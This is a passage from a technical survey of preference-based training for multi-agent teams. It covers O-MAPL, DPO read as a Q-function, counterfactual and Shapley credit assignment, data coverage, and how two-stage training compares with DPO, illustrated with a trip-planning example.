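A trajectory's score in the Bradley-Terry formula is the sum of its implied rewards. If this trajectory had only one step and its rival scored 0.30, the predicted chance of preferring it would be $\sigma(0.48) \approx 62\%$. A label in its favour pushes up both local Q-values equally. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2 instead, it would push up the first agent's Q-value four times as strongly as the second's.

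Each training step makes three updates. The first adjusts the local Q-functions and the mixing weights to minimise

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\sum_{t} r^w_t - \sum_{t} r^l_t\Big) \;-\; \sum_t \phi(r_t), \qquad \phi(r) = r - \tfrac{1}{2}r^2$$

where $w$ and $l$ mark the winning and losing trajectories. The function $\phi$ is the regulariser. It is largest at $r = 1$, so it draws the implied rewards towards 1 and, like IPL's penalty, stops them from growing indefinitely.

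The second update fits the local values. Computing the soft value exactly would mean summing over all the joint actions, so Bui and colleagues use the extreme-value loss, which needs only the actions in the recordings:

$$\mathcal{J} = \mathbb{E}\left[e^{z} - z - 1\right], \qquad z = \frac{Q_{\text{tot}} - V_{\text{tot}}}{\eta}$$

Setting the derivative of the loss to zero shows that the loss is smallest when $e^z$ averages 1, which happens when $V_{\text{tot}}$ equals the soft value. In the example with Q-values of 2 and 1, setting $V_{\text{tot}}$ to the soft value of 1.62 makes $e^z$ equal to 1.46 for the first action and 0.54 for the second, which average 1.

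The third update trains the policies by weighted imitation. Agent $i$ maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[e^{z} \log \pi_i(a_i \mid o_i)\right]$$

so it copies the recorded actions but gives more weight to those that did well for the team. In the same example, the better action counts 2.7 times as much as the other. The log-probability of a joint action is the sum of the agents' log-probabilities, so agents that each maximise their own term also maximise the team's total. They all use the same weight $e^z$, however, so one agent's mistake still counts against its partners' good choices, as in MARLHF and MADPO.

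### Why the mixing is linear, and what that costs

With linear mixing, the implied reward is a weighted sum of local values. The function $-\log\sigma$ is convex, or bowl-shaped, and it stays convex in the local values when applied to a weighted sum of them, so training can't get stuck in a dip that isn't the lowest point. Bui and colleagues show that the loss is no longer convex when the mixing network has a second, nonlinear layer, and they cite earlier work in which such networks overfitted small datasets.

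O-MAPL proves that the loss is convex in the Q-values when the weights are fixed, and in the weights when the Q-values are fixed. The proof doesn't cover learning both together, which is what O-MAPL does. Suppose the labels fit best when the product of a weight $w$ and a Q-value $q$ is 1. A weight of 2 with a Q-value of 0.5 fits perfectly, and so does a weight of 0.5 with a Q-value of 2. Halfway between them, both numbers are 1.25 and their product is 1.56, which fits worse. If the loss were convex in both together, the midpoint would fit just as well. The loss also isn't generally convex in the parameters of the neural networks that produce the Q-values.

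A sum with fixed weights also can't represent actions that are good only in combination, such as the morning train and lunch in the second city, because each agent's actions keep the same ranking whatever its partners do.

O-MAPL's implementation is more flexible than its theory because the network that produces the weights and the constant $b$ for $Q_{\text{tot}}$ also takes the joint action as input. It could in principle give a matching train and lunch a bonus that neither local Q-function contains. But the agents still choose independently, so if the recordings contain both good combinations equally often, weighted imitation teaches each agent to pick each option half the time.

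Reward-model methods can make the same simplification. Mu, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Agent-Specific Preference*, fit a reward model for each agent from comparisons made by that agent's own judge, then add up the rewards. They prove that this leads to a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies that no agent can improve by changing only its own policy. A team that always books Lisbon could be in equilibrium even if the traveller would rather go to Porto, because an agent that switched alone would split the trip between two cities.

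### Results on StarCraft and simulated robots

Bui and colleagues tested O-MAPL on 19 StarCraft battles and three simulated robots whose joints are controlled by different agents. No people labelled the data, because the researchers knew of no human preference dataset for teams of this kind. One set of labels came from a rule that preferred whichever trajectory came from the more skilled group of agents. GPT-4o produced the other set from a summary of how each battle ended, including the survivors' health, the deaths on both sides and the number of steps. Labelling 2,000 pairs for each of the 19 battles cost $42.53. The robot trajectories had no such readable summary, so they got only rule-based labels, for 1,000 pairs per robot.

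The table gives the average of the 19 win rates for each method and the average total reward for each robot.

| Method | StarCraft wins, rule labels (%) | StarCraft wins, GPT-4o labels (%) | Hopper | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Imitating the preferred trajectories | 25.8 | 29.9 | 808 | 1,304 | 4,120 |
| IPL for each agent separately | 22.8 | 26.6 | 782 | 1,312 | 4,029 |
| Reward model, then reinforcement learning | 24.4 | 29.5 | 890 | 1,334 | 4,234 |
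| Local Q-functions with all weights fixed at 1 | 32.5 | 35.6 | 847 | 1,376 | 4,288 |
| O-MAPL | 35.1 | 38.5 | 1,114 | 1,406 | 4,382 |

O-MAPL came first or tied for first in 35 of the 38 StarCraft comparisons. The standard deviations are often around 20 percentage points, so the gap on any one battle is uncertain, and the consistency across battles is better evidence than any single result. Hopper is the only robot for which the gap is large compared with the variation between runs.

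Most of the improvement came from fitting one preference formula to the whole team. When each agent trained separately, IPL did worse than plain imitation on StarCraft, because training treated the team's result as if each agent had produced it alone. Summing the local Q-functions raised the average win rate by 9 to 10 points, and learning the weights in that sum added less than 3 points more.

The two-stage baseline may be weak. With rule labels, it won 49.0% of the time in a battle called "corridor", while imitating the preferred trajectories won 89.3% and O-MAPL won 93.2%. A reward model that does so much worse than imitation may need better tuning, as the earlier hopping-robot baseline did. These results therefore don't show that direct value learning beats a well-built two-stage method.

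Every method did better on StarCraft with GPT-4o's labels than with the rule's. This is probably because the rule ranks a skilled team's recording higher even when that team played badly, while GPT-4o had information about how the battle ended. Both kinds of label are much more uniform than labels from a group of travellers would be.

### From a few dozen actions to text

Liu and colleagues call value-based methods "typically ineffective" for training language models because they have so many possible actions. A StarCraft unit in these experiments has at most 70 actions, so a network can output a Q-value for each one. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has $10^{100}$ possible itinerary entries of 20 tokens.

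O-MAPL's value and policy updates use only recorded actions, so it never has to list every possible one, but a large number of possible actions can still leave few examples of each. A StarCraft unit attacks the same enemy thousands of times across the recordings, which gives the Q-function many examples of that action, whereas a particular description of a day in Porto may appear only once. The Q-function's values for all other descriptions are then guesses, and weighted imitation can only make the recorded descriptions more or less likely.

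Direct value learning avoids the errors that an imperfect reward model introduces into a critic, but the rewards implied by the learned value function can still be wrong because it is trained on the same scarce labels.

One way to avoid the huge number of actions is to treat each token as an action. The situation is then the text so far. A language model already outputs a score for every token, called a logit, and can output Q-values instead. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) uses this approach to find paths through a network of points. A program rewards the model for reaching the target and penalises steps between points that aren't connected.

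Pretrained language models are awkward to adapt to value learning because they are trained to predict the next token, while a Q-value has to predict future reward. *Q-SFT* (2024) explains that standard value learning therefore requires changes to the model, such as adding an output layer with untrained weights. It proposes doing Q-learning through supervised fine-tuning instead, for multi-turn tasks such as dialogue. Both approaches learn from task rewards, so a trainer with only preference pairs would still need to connect the Q-values to people's choices.

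### Reading a DPO model as a Q-function

DPO already makes this connection, according to Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*. Treat each token as an action and set $\gamma = 1$. Adding a token to a text always produces the same new text, so the next situation is certain. The formula for the best policy and the inverse Bellman equation then become

$$\eta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} = Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_t), \qquad r(s_t,a_t) = Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_{t+1})$$

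The difference $Q - V$ is the advantage of a token, meaning how much better it is than the soft value of the text so far. Subtracting the first equation from the second and adding up over the answer gives

$$\sum_t r(s_t,a_t) = V(s_0) + \eta\sum_t \log\frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

The intermediate values cancel when the drops in soft value are added up over an answer. For example, if a three-token answer has soft values of 1.2, 0.9 and 1.5 before ending at 0, the drops are 0.3, −0.6 and 1.5, which sum to the starting value of 1.2. Two answers to the same request share that starting value, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, leaving the DPO loss. A model trained with DPO therefore also learns values, and its log-ratios serve as advantages.

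The cancellation requires both answers to begin with the same request and run to the end. IPL's robot clips may start in different positions and stop midway, so IPL has to learn $V$ separately.

If the log-ratios are advantages, they should show which words made an answer bad, even though each label covers the whole answer. Rafailov and colleagues checked this in a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained on summaries of Reddit posts. In one summary about a job offer, they changed "38k" to "250k" and "entry level position" to "management position". The model's token-level rewards changed at the false words and barely anywhere else. The researchers describe this as early, qualitative evidence and call for larger studies.

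They also tested the idea by searching for summaries with a high total log-probability under the trained model, which in theory should also have high reward. Keeping the five most promising partial summaries at each step raised the win rate against the preferred human-labelled summaries by 10–15%. Searching more widely made the summaries much longer and lowered the win rate, which suggests that the search had begun to exploit errors in the implied reward.

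The same equations help explain why DPO can make preferred answers less likely. The log-ratio, averaged over outputs from the reference policy, equals minus a KL divergence, so it must be negative once the model changes. In the example with two actions, the better action's probability rises from 50% to 73% and the other's falls to 27%, and the average log-ratio is −0.12. Developers often create the reference policy by fine-tuning a model on the preferred answers, which makes those answers typical of its outputs. We should therefore expect DPO to lower their probability on average.

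Nath and colleagues rely on this reading for teams, in their proof about partners who modify an agent's suggestions, because the Q-function behind a DPO policy assumes that each action takes effect as written. A traveller's unpredictable reply also breaks the cancellation, because it makes the next situation uncertain. O-MAPL's implementation has a similar weakness. It subtracts the value of the next situation that occurred, although the equation calls for the average value of all the situations that could have followed.

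MADPO adds up the agents' log-ratios, so on this reading it already learns a team advantage as a sum of local advantages, with every weight fixed at 1. This closely resembles the simpler, fixed-weight baseline from the StarCraft experiments. O-MAPL's learned weights could in principle be added to MADPO, but they improved StarCraft results by fewer than three percentage points, and O-MAPL's experiments did not include language models.

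## Dividing one verdict among several agents

Suppose the traveller prefers itinerary A to B because its hotel is much better, even though its restaurants are worse. Keep the earlier scores of 1.8 for A and 1.0 for B, and imagine that we also knew how the traveller would rate the two plans with their halves swapped:

| | A's restaurants | B's restaurants |
|---|---:|---:|
| A's hotel | 1.8 | 2.2 |
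| B's hotel | 0.5 | 1.0 |

B's restaurants improve the trip whichever hotel they are paired with. The label records only that A is better, so two-stage training and MADPO, with its shared weight, both push the activities agent towards A's restaurants.

### One signal for every agent

A shared signal also rewards an agent that did nothing if its partner did well, and it includes random variation from the agent's partners. If nine agents each add an independent random amount of equal variance to the score, eight-ninths of the variance in each agent's signal comes from the other eight.

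In *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs*, Ben-Gal and Tong (2026) prove that a shared reward still gives each agent the correct update on average, provided the agents keep making new attempts. An idle agent's text is unrelated to the score, so its rewards push it in random directions and don't make it more idle.

The proof also implies that if the shared reward is already right on average, a division of credit with the same average can help only by being less noisy.

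### Rewarding only the agent whose work was used

Some teams choose between their agents' outputs instead of merging them. Suppose each agent writes a complete itinerary, and a program called a router picks one to send to the traveller. Ben-Gal and Tong prove that rewarding only the agent whose plan was sent gives the wrong update, even on average.

In one example, the router picks agent 1's answer 80% of the time, and each answer earns a reward of 1 or 0. Agent 1's contribution is the amount by which the expected reward would fall if the router had only agent 2's answer.

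| Value of answers 1 and 2 | Average payment to agent 1 if only the chosen agent earns | Agent 1's contribution | Reward taken from agent 2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 and 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 | −0.8 | 0.8 |

In every row, the payment equals the contribution plus the reward taken from agent 2. The proof has the same structure. Let $U_1$ and $U_2$ be the expected rewards that the two agents collect when the router chooses them, so the team's expected reward is $J = U_1 + U_2$. Paying only the chosen agent moves agent 1's parameters along

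$$\nabla_{\theta_1} U_1 = \nabla_{\theta_1} J - \nabla_{\theta_1} U_2$$

The last term is the error. Agent 1 gains by getting the router to choose it more often, even when agent 2's plan is just as good. The error vanishes if the router ignores what the agents write, for example by picking at random.

### Removing an agent and scoring again

The contribution in the table is an example of counterfactual credit, which compares what happened with what would have happened without the agent:

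$$\Delta_i = R - R_{-i}$$

Here $R$ is the team's score and $R_{-i}$ is its score without agent $i$. Subtracting $R_{-i}$ from $R$ doesn't change agent $i$'s average update, because $R_{-i}$ doesn't depend on what agent $i$ wrote. The probabilities of the agent's possible outputs add up to 1, so a number that is the same for all of them has no effect on the average. If $R_{-i}$ rises and falls with chance variation in the partners' outputs, subtracting it removes that variation from agent $i$'s training signal.

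Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, apply this to two agents that solve maths problems. A Thinker writes out its reasoning, a Solver reads it and gives an answer, and a program checks the answer. Their method, CCPO, has the Solver answer again without the reasoning. The Thinker earns credit only if its reasoning changed the result, so it gets none for problems the Solver could do alone. The Solver can't be tested the same way, because removing it would leave no answer to check, so it learns from a combination of the scores for its two answers.

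With the GRPO algorithm, CCPO beat a shared reward in 13 of 18 comparisons across four models and five benchmarks. On MATH500, it scored 1 to 2.2 percentage points higher for all four models, which is 5 to 11 problems out of 500. On AMC23, where each problem is worth 2.5 points, the differences ranged from a gain of 15 points to a loss of 12.5. With another algorithm, GSPO, CCPO scored 1.4 points higher than the shared reward on MATH500 for one model and 2.6 points lower for another. These results are mixed, even though CCPO had the benefit of extra calls to the answer checker.

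Ben-Gal and Tong's experiments suggest that team size affects how the shared reward and the removal signal compare. They trained 3-billion-parameter agents on school maths problems, with a router choosing one answer. With three agents, the shared reward raised accuracy by 4.6 points and the removal signal by 3.4, but the gap between them was well within the noise. With nine agents, they put identical copies of an agent in the same team and gave them different signals. The copy with the removal signal beat the copy with the shared reward in 24 of 30 comparisons. At a higher learning rate, 4 of 10 shared-reward copies became markedly worse than the untrained agent, while none of the removal-signal copies did.

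These results may not carry over to MARLHF, which normalised its advantages on most tasks. Ben-Gal and Tong left out GRPO's step of dividing rewards by the group's standard deviation. When they measured noise with that step included, their least noisy usable signal for three-agent teams became noisier than the shared reward.

### Replacing one message and running the rest again

Deleting an agent changes what its partners read. *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) shows that in a chain of agents this can add an error to the credit that more samples don't remove. The error is the same for every message the agent could have written, so it doesn't affect which message looks best, but it can distort comparisons between agents.

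Their method, C3, keeps the agent and changes its message:

1. Return to the moment when the agent wrote.
2. Sample several alternative messages from the same agent.
3. Let the rest of the team finish the task several times from each message, and average the scores.
4. Credit each message with its average minus the average for the others.

If three possible hotel bookings lead to average scores of 1.8, 1.2 and 0.9, the first earns $1.8 - 1.05 = 0.75$.

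With $n$ alternatives and $B$ continuations shared equally among them, the noise in each credit has variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2 n^2}{B(n-1)}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the final score after a given message. Four alternatives with four continuations each reduce this to a third of $\sigma^2$, at a cost of 16 scored attempts for every message the trainer wants to assess.

On a two-agent maths team, ranking alternative messages using four continuations each gave a rank correlation of 0.69 with a reference ranking from 16 continuations. Two such reference rankings correlated at 0.73 with each other, so four continuations ranked the messages almost as well as 16. A critic trained on the same attempts reached 0.29, which fits the poor results Liu and colleagues had with critics. In training, C3 beat MAGRPO, which gives the whole team one score, by 8.3 points on MATH500.

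C3 requires a record of everything that affects the later steps. A maths team meets this condition because its agents read only recorded text. A trip-planning team doesn't if a real traveller comments on the first draft, since nobody can rerun that step to see how the traveller would have reacted to a different hotel.

Old logs can't fill this gap. Zhang (2026) proves that recorded text may not show whether an action helped or hurt, in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey that found only four multi-agent methods among 56 main ways of assigning credit. Suppose an agent books garden restaurants on dry days and indoor ones on wet days, every traveller is happy, and the log omits the weather. Gardens might be the better choice overall, because they are pleasant in any weather and indoor rooms are stifling on dry days. Or indoor rooms might be better, because they are always fine and gardens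 are miserable in the rain. The log would look the same in both cases.

### Averaging over every order

Removing each agent in turn gives credits that needn't add up to the team's result. With itinerary B as the baseline, removing an agent from A means replacing its half with B's. From the table at the start of this section, the logistics agent's credit is $1.8 - 0.5 = 1.3$, and the activities agent's is $1.8 - 2.2 = -0.4$. The credits total 0.9, but A beats B by only 0.8.

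The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, fixes this by adding the agents in every possible order and averaging what each one contributes:

| Order | Logistics agent | Activities agent |
|---|---:|---:|
| Logistics first (1.0 → 2.2 → 1.8) | +1.2 | −0.4 |
| Activities first (1.0 → 0.5 → 1.8) | +1.3 | −0.5 |
| Average | +1.25 | −0.45 |

The averages add up to 0.8, and the activities agent now has negative credit although its team won. For $n$ agents the general formula is

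$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}}\big[v(\text{earlier agents with } i) - v(\text{earlier agents})\big]$$

The sum covers all $n!$ orders, the earlier agents are those that join before agent $i$, and $v$ is the gain over the starting point when only the agents in the brackets are present.

Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, propose these credits for teams of language models. To score a group that lacks one agent, they would replay an attempt up to that agent's first message, then replace the agent with a silent or frozen model while the others write new messages. They report no experiments. A team of ten agents has $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ groups to score, so a large team would have to rely on estimates.

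The choice of stand-in also matters. If the absent agent's half comes from another attempt by the current team, as B's does here, Ben-Gal and Tong's results imply that every step of the calculation gives the right update on average. With a frozen or silent stand-in, the results guarantee this only for the step where the agent joins last. The other steps partly reward the activities agent for choosing restaurants that suit the frozen model's hotel, even though the current team might never book that hotel.

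No fixed number per agent can describe a team whose agents depend on each other. In the earlier example of trains and lunches, both matching plans score 1 and both mixtures score 0. With one matching plan as the baseline, the Shapley value gives each agent in the other plan zero credit, but removing either one lowers the score by a full point. Ben-Gal and Tong prove that, in general, an agent's contribution has to depend on which partners are present.

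### Asking who contributed more

A judge can also compare the agents directly, as in Kang and colleagues' method. *MARS-RA* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does this for simulated robots that herd sheep, collect balls or pass through a doorway together. At each step, Gemini 2.5 Pro compares the camera views of two robots and decides which robot is contributing more. The Bradley-Terry model turns these choices into one score per robot, and the scores become shares $\psi$ that add up to 1. Scores of 1.0 and 0.2 give shares of 0.69 and 0.31.

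Each robot then receives a bonus for any change in its share:

$$F_t = \gamma\,\psi_{t+1} - \psi_t$$

With $\gamma = 1$, a robot whose share falls from 0.69 to 0.50 receives a bonus of −0.19. The share is zero at the end of the task, so the bonuses over a whole attempt add up to minus the first share, whatever the robot did in between. The comparisons can therefore speed up learning without changing which behaviour is best, but a task reward is still needed to define success.

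MARS-RA succeeded in more than 47% of attempts on each task, while no rival method reached 50% on any task. Gemini's choices matched the simulator's detailed reward more than 70% of the time. Asking Gemini to score each robot directly worked less well on these tasks, but about equally well in a cooking game with more explicit goals.

Mu and colleagues give each agent a judge that compares two trajectories for that agent, which may differ only because that agent changed its policy. This avoids comparing agents that have different jobs. Their proof assumes that the judge prefers the new version exactly when it raises the team's expected return. In travel planning, a judge that saw only the restaurant choices would break this assumption if it preferred an excellent restaurant in a city the travellers had already left.

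The agents can also divide the credit themselves. In a second method from Li and colleagues, SEPO, the Thinker and the Solver rate themselves and each other, and the ratings adjust a reward of 1 or −1 from the answer checker. If the Thinker's share is 0.7 on one attempt and averages 0.5 over the group, its reward is 1.04 for a correct answer and −1.04 for a wrong one. On MATH500, SEPO scored 1.4 points higher than the shared reward for one team and 0.2 points higher for another, with no gain for a third.

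### Adding agents' labels to direct training

Kou and colleagues' version of DPO adds one label per agent, indicating which of the two trajectories that agent did better in. For the trip, A would be labeled as having the better hotel and B as having the better restaurants. This requires two extra judgments per pair, though annotators might supply one of them by identifying the agent at fault in a written rationale.

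The method trains a predictor on 500 pairs with both kinds of label. The predictor then labels 3,000 more pairs and scores each agent's part in them. If it scores A's hotel at 1 and A's restaurants at −1, a softmax turns these scores into weights of 0.88 and 0.12. Direct training then pulls the logistics agent strongly towards A's hotel and the activities agent only weakly towards A's restaurants.

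For the losing itinerary, the method reverses the weights. If B's hotel scores −1 and its restaurants 1, the hotel gets the weight of 0.88, and training mainly makes that hotel choice less likely. Removing the reversal lowered average returns by 21% to 30% on four StarCraft datasets. Kou and colleagues describe the reversal as learning from good agents in both trajectories. But their loss still makes B's good restaurants slightly less likely, so the reversal reduces the penalty on good choices without reinforcing them.

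The method beat a team version of CPL, another direct method, on 21 of 24 StarCraft datasets. Scripts generated all the labels, using the game's true reward to label teams and the known skill of the policy controlling each unit to label agents. Someone training a new team of language models has no such record of each agent's skill. The predictor is also close to a reward model, although the method does no reinforcement learning with it.

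### What human preferences would require

None of these experiments used human labels. The maths teams learned from answer checkers, which can grade thousands of alternative attempts. With human preferences, the nearest equivalent is the reward model in two-stage training, which can score itineraries that nobody has judged.

Swapped itineraries are easy to produce when neither agent sees the other's work and planning takes one turn. Four attempts at a request then provide four logistics halves and four activities halves, which combine into 16 plans without either agent writing anything new. If all four attempts come from the current team, the mixtures are typical of what that team produces, so the reward model should be about as accurate on them as on the originals. Removing the activities agent, by contrast, would leave blank meals in the itinerary, and the training data may contain nothing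 similar.

Even so, the reward model would need to be more accurate than it is for ranking whole trips, because each credit is the difference between two predictions. If the predictions have independent errors, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, the error in their difference has a standard deviation of about 0.7. That is larger than the 0.4 improvement B's restaurants make to itinerary A.

Direct training can also score any itinerary, using MADPO's log-ratios. But in a decentralised team each score is a sum of one term per agent, so swapping in B's restaurants changes the total by the same amount whichever hotel is booked. That amount comes entirely from the activities agent's own log-ratios, so the credit repeats what the agent has already learned and can't reflect a clash with the train. A more accurate implicit reward would have the same limitation.

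Direct training can assign counterfactual credit without rescoring if the trainer chooses the pairs differently. The traveller could compare A with a version of A that has B's restaurants. The hotel is the same in both, so the logistics agent's log-ratios cancel and only the activities agent learns from the label. This requires an extra judgment for each agent, and the two options may be close. With scores of 1.8 and 2.2, only about 60% of travellers would choose the better restaurants.

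Trips planned over several turns would need new attempts, because a different first draft leads to different comments. When the right choice depends on the partner, such pairs can also cancel each other out, as in the Porto and Lisbon example.

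## Which comparisons the data must contain

Coverage is the extent to which the labelled trajectories include the behaviours that training must choose between. A traveller who compares itinerary A with itinerary B, for example, judges only two of the four combinations of their hotels and restaurants. A's hotel with B's restaurants might be better than either itinerary, but the label doesn't show whether it is. Teams need more coverage than single agents because the number of joint behaviours multiplies with each added agent. If each agent has 10 reasonable options, two agents have 100 joint plans and five have 100,000. Liu and colleagues give this growth as a reason why preference data collected in advance may fail to teach a team to cooperate.

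Five agents with 10 options each have 100,000 possible plans, too many for anyone to label. Zhang and colleagues study a smaller requirement called unilateral coverage, under which the data must contain the best joint behaviour and every departure from it by a single agent. In this example, that means 46 plans: the best one plus nine alternatives for each agent. They prove that unilateral coverage is enough in a certain class of games, and that data on the best joint behaviour alone is not.

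### Two games with the same labels

The proof concerns agents that may each have their own reward, so the aim is a Nash equilibrium, where no agent gains by changing only its own strategy. The proof uses two small games in which player 1 picks a row of the payoff table and wants a high number, while player 2 picks a column and wants a low one.

| | Game 1: left | Game 1: right | Game 2: left | Game 2: right |
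|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Top | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bottom | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

In game 1, player 1 does better with top whatever player 2 does, and player 2 does better with left, so the equilibrium is top-left. In game 2, the equilibrium is bottom-right.

Suppose the data contain only these two outcomes. They cover the equilibrium of both games, but each outcome is worth 0.5 in either game, so every label is a coin flip and no number of labels can show which game the players are in. Let $p$ be the probability that the trained player 1 picks top, and $q$ the probability that player 2 picks left. The total that the players could gain by each changing alone is

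$$\text{Game 1: } \frac{(1-p) + (1-q)}{2}, \qquad \text{Game 2: } \frac{p+q}{2}$$

These add up to 1, so any trained pair of policies is at least 0.5 away from equilibrium in one of the games. Comparisons of top-right with top-left would distinguish the two games. Under the Bradley-Terry model, labels that reflect player 1's interests would favour top-right 62% of the time in game 1 and 38% in game 2.

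Zhang and colleagues measure coverage with a matrix built from the labelled pairs. If $\psi(\tau)$ is a list of numbers describing trajectory $\tau$, the matrix and the uncertainty about the reward gap between two trajectories whose descriptions differ by $d$ are

$$\Sigma = I + \sum_{(\tau,\tau')}\big(\psi(\tau)-\psi(\tau')\big)\big(\psi(\tau)-\psi(\tau')\big)^\top, \qquad u(d) = \sqrt{d^\top \Sigma^{-1} d}$$

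If each of the four outcomes has its own feature, 100 comparisons of top-left with bottom-right reduce the uncertainty about the gap between them from 1.41 to 0.10. The same comparisons reduce the uncertainty about the gap between top-left and top-right only to 1.23, and more comparisons of the same kind can never bring it below 1.22.

These players are opponents, and a team with one shared reward is an easier case. For a single agent, data on the best policy are enough if the trainer is pessimistic and assumes the worst about behaviour the data don't cover. A trainer can treat the team as one agent that picks joint actions, so the same argument should apply. The counterexample therefore doesn't show that a trip-planning team would fail on data that included the best trip.

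But the trainer rarely knows whether the best trip is in the data. In the previous section's example, the best trip combined A's hotel with B's restaurants. If that mixture swapped scores with the opposite one, B's hotel with A's restaurants, A would still beat B by 0.8 and people comparing the two would give the same labels. But to improve on A, the team should switch to B's restaurants in the first case and to B's hotel in the second. The trainer can tell the two cases apart only if some comparisons include a mixture.

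The positive theorem assumes that rewards and the probabilities of what happens next are linear functions of known features, that every agent sees the full situation, and that each agent has its own Bradley-Terry labels. Under these assumptions, the shortfall from equilibrium is at most proportional to the largest uncertainty over all departures by a single agent. Decentralised language model teams meet none of these conditions as stated, since each agent sees only part of the situation and one label covers the whole team. The algorithm in the proof is also too slow to run, so the experiments use a different one.

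### Four games and four mixtures of data

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea in four simulated games and generated labels from the games' true scores. They mixed recordings of expert teams, expert teams with one weaker member, teams of only weaker members and teams that moved at random. In Reference, each agent has to reach a target that only its partner knows. In Overcooked, two cooks gather ingredients, prepare dishes and serve them. The table gives average scores, and higher is better.

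| Dataset (expert : one weaker : all weaker : random) | Reference | Overcooked |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 : 1 : 1 : 1 | −18.9 | 238.9 |
| 2 : 1 : 0 : 1 | −18.8 | 221.8 |
| 3 : 0 : 0 : 1 | −18.8 | 35.3 |
| 4 : 0 : 0 : 0 | −29.0 | 3.4 |

Expert recordings alone did worst in both games. The reward model learned little from comparing one good performance with another.

The second and third rows test unilateral coverage most directly, because they differ only in whether a quarter of the data comes from expert teams or from teams with one weaker member. In Overcooked, using the teams with a weaker member raised the score from 35 to 222, and from 50 to 215 with a second learning algorithm. In Reference it made no difference, and the improvement came from adding random play. In Spread, all four datasets gave nearly the same score. In Tag, which demands precise movements, the share of expert recordings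 mattered more than variety. The evidence for mixed-quality data is fairly strong, but the evidence for one-agent departures specifically comes mostly from Overcooked.

Larger teams did poorly. In Spread, agents trained on the second mixture scored −31.1 per agent in teams of four, well above the −50.8 for random movement. In teams of seven, they scored −25.5, slightly below the −23.6 for random movement. Gaps in the data's coverage may be part of the reason, but larger teams are harder to train even when the reward is known.

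### Smoother rewards and a penalty for unfamiliar actions

Good coverage didn't make training reliable by itself, so Zhang and colleagues added two techniques. The first deals with reward models that put nearly all of a trajectory's reward on a few steps. The Bradley-Terry loss allows this because it depends only on the sum. Their regulariser penalises jumps between neighbouring steps:

$$\frac{\alpha}{\text{Var}(r)}\sum_{h=1}^{H-1}(r_h - r_{h+1})^2$$

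Rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 4 have the same sum as four rewards of 1, but the squared differences between consecutive rewards add up to 16 instead of 0. The penalty also discourages shortcuts, such as recognising expert teams by their opening moves. Removing it lowered the score from −18.9 to −21.9 in Reference and from −20.8 to −22.2 in Spread, while scores in the other two games improved slightly. MARLHF needs the penalty less because its policy update already adds up the rewards of all turns.

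The other technique is a form of pessimism. An imitation model learns how often the recorded teams took each action in each situation, and training adds $\beta\log\pi_b$ to the reward, where $\pi_b$ is that frequency. With $\beta = 1$, the reward falls by 0.69 for an action recorded half the time and by 4.61 for one recorded 1% of the time. Predicted rewards have a standard deviation of 1, so the rare action is worth taking only if its predicted reward is about 3.9 standard deviations higher.

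Without this penalty, the agents scored zero in Overcooked. They scored 150 with $\beta = 1$ and 239 with $\beta = 10$. In Tag, the score rose from 4 with $\beta = 0$ to 29 with $\beta = 10$. A strong penalty can hide a poor reward model, because the agents mostly repeat recorded actions. But imitation alone doesn't explain the Overcooked result, since the same penalty with expert-only recordings gave a score of 3.4.

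The KL penalty in MARLHF and MADPO has a similar effect, but it compares the agents with the reference policy instead of the recordings. The recordings are close to the reference policy's behavior when the pairs come from that policy, but may differ greatly from it when another model wrote them.

### When one method can represent what the other cannot

Two-stage training and DPO share an optimum only if the reward model can represent the true reward and the policy can represent the best policy. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) work out what happens when one or both conditions fail. Their results are for single models, and the table assumes unlimited data.

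| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can represent the best policy** | Both methods find it | DPO finds it, two-stage training may not |
| **Policy cannot** | Two-stage training finds the best policy available, DPO may not | Either method can win |

A reward model that is too simple passes its errors on to the policy, which DPO avoids by not training a separate reward model. If the policy is too simple, two-stage training optimizes it to earn as much reward as possible, whereas DPO optimizes it to predict people's choices, and the policy that best predicts those choices may not earn the most reward.

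A decentralised team can be too weak in this sense however large its models are, as in the earlier example, where the hotel and restaurants must be in the same city. Let the reward be 1 for a matching plan and 0 for a mismatched one, with $\eta = 0.1$ and a reference policy that picks Porto or Lisbon with equal probability. DPO leaves both agents at the reference policy, where they match half the time and the objective is 0.50. With an accurate reward model, reinforcement learning can lead both agents to pick Porto almost always. Each agent's KL divergence from the reference policy is then about 0.69, for a total of about 1.39, so the objective is $1 - 0.1 \times 1.39 \approx 0.86$.

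Shi and colleagues prove that collecting new pairs during training doesn't always close this kind of gap. In their analysis, when neither model is adequate but both have equivalent limitations, the two methods perform equally well on fixed data, and DPO with new pairs can beat both. The reward model in that comparison is fitted only once, so the result doesn't show that DPO would beat MARLHF, which updates its reward model every round.

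Experiments tested the predictions on GPT-2 Large, a 774-million-parameter model, with another model as the judge. Two-stage training did better when the first half of the policy's layers was frozen, while DPO did better when the policy was unrestricted and only the last part of the reward model was trained.

### How many labels each method needs

Even when both models are adequate, a DPO policy has more to learn than a reward model, which only has to score the finished answer. The policy also has to learn, at every word, how good the rest of the answer is likely to be, and that depends on what the reference model tends to write next. For example, a traveller might care only about a hotel's price and location, but the right probability for the first word of the hotel's name also depends on what the reference model usually writes after that word.

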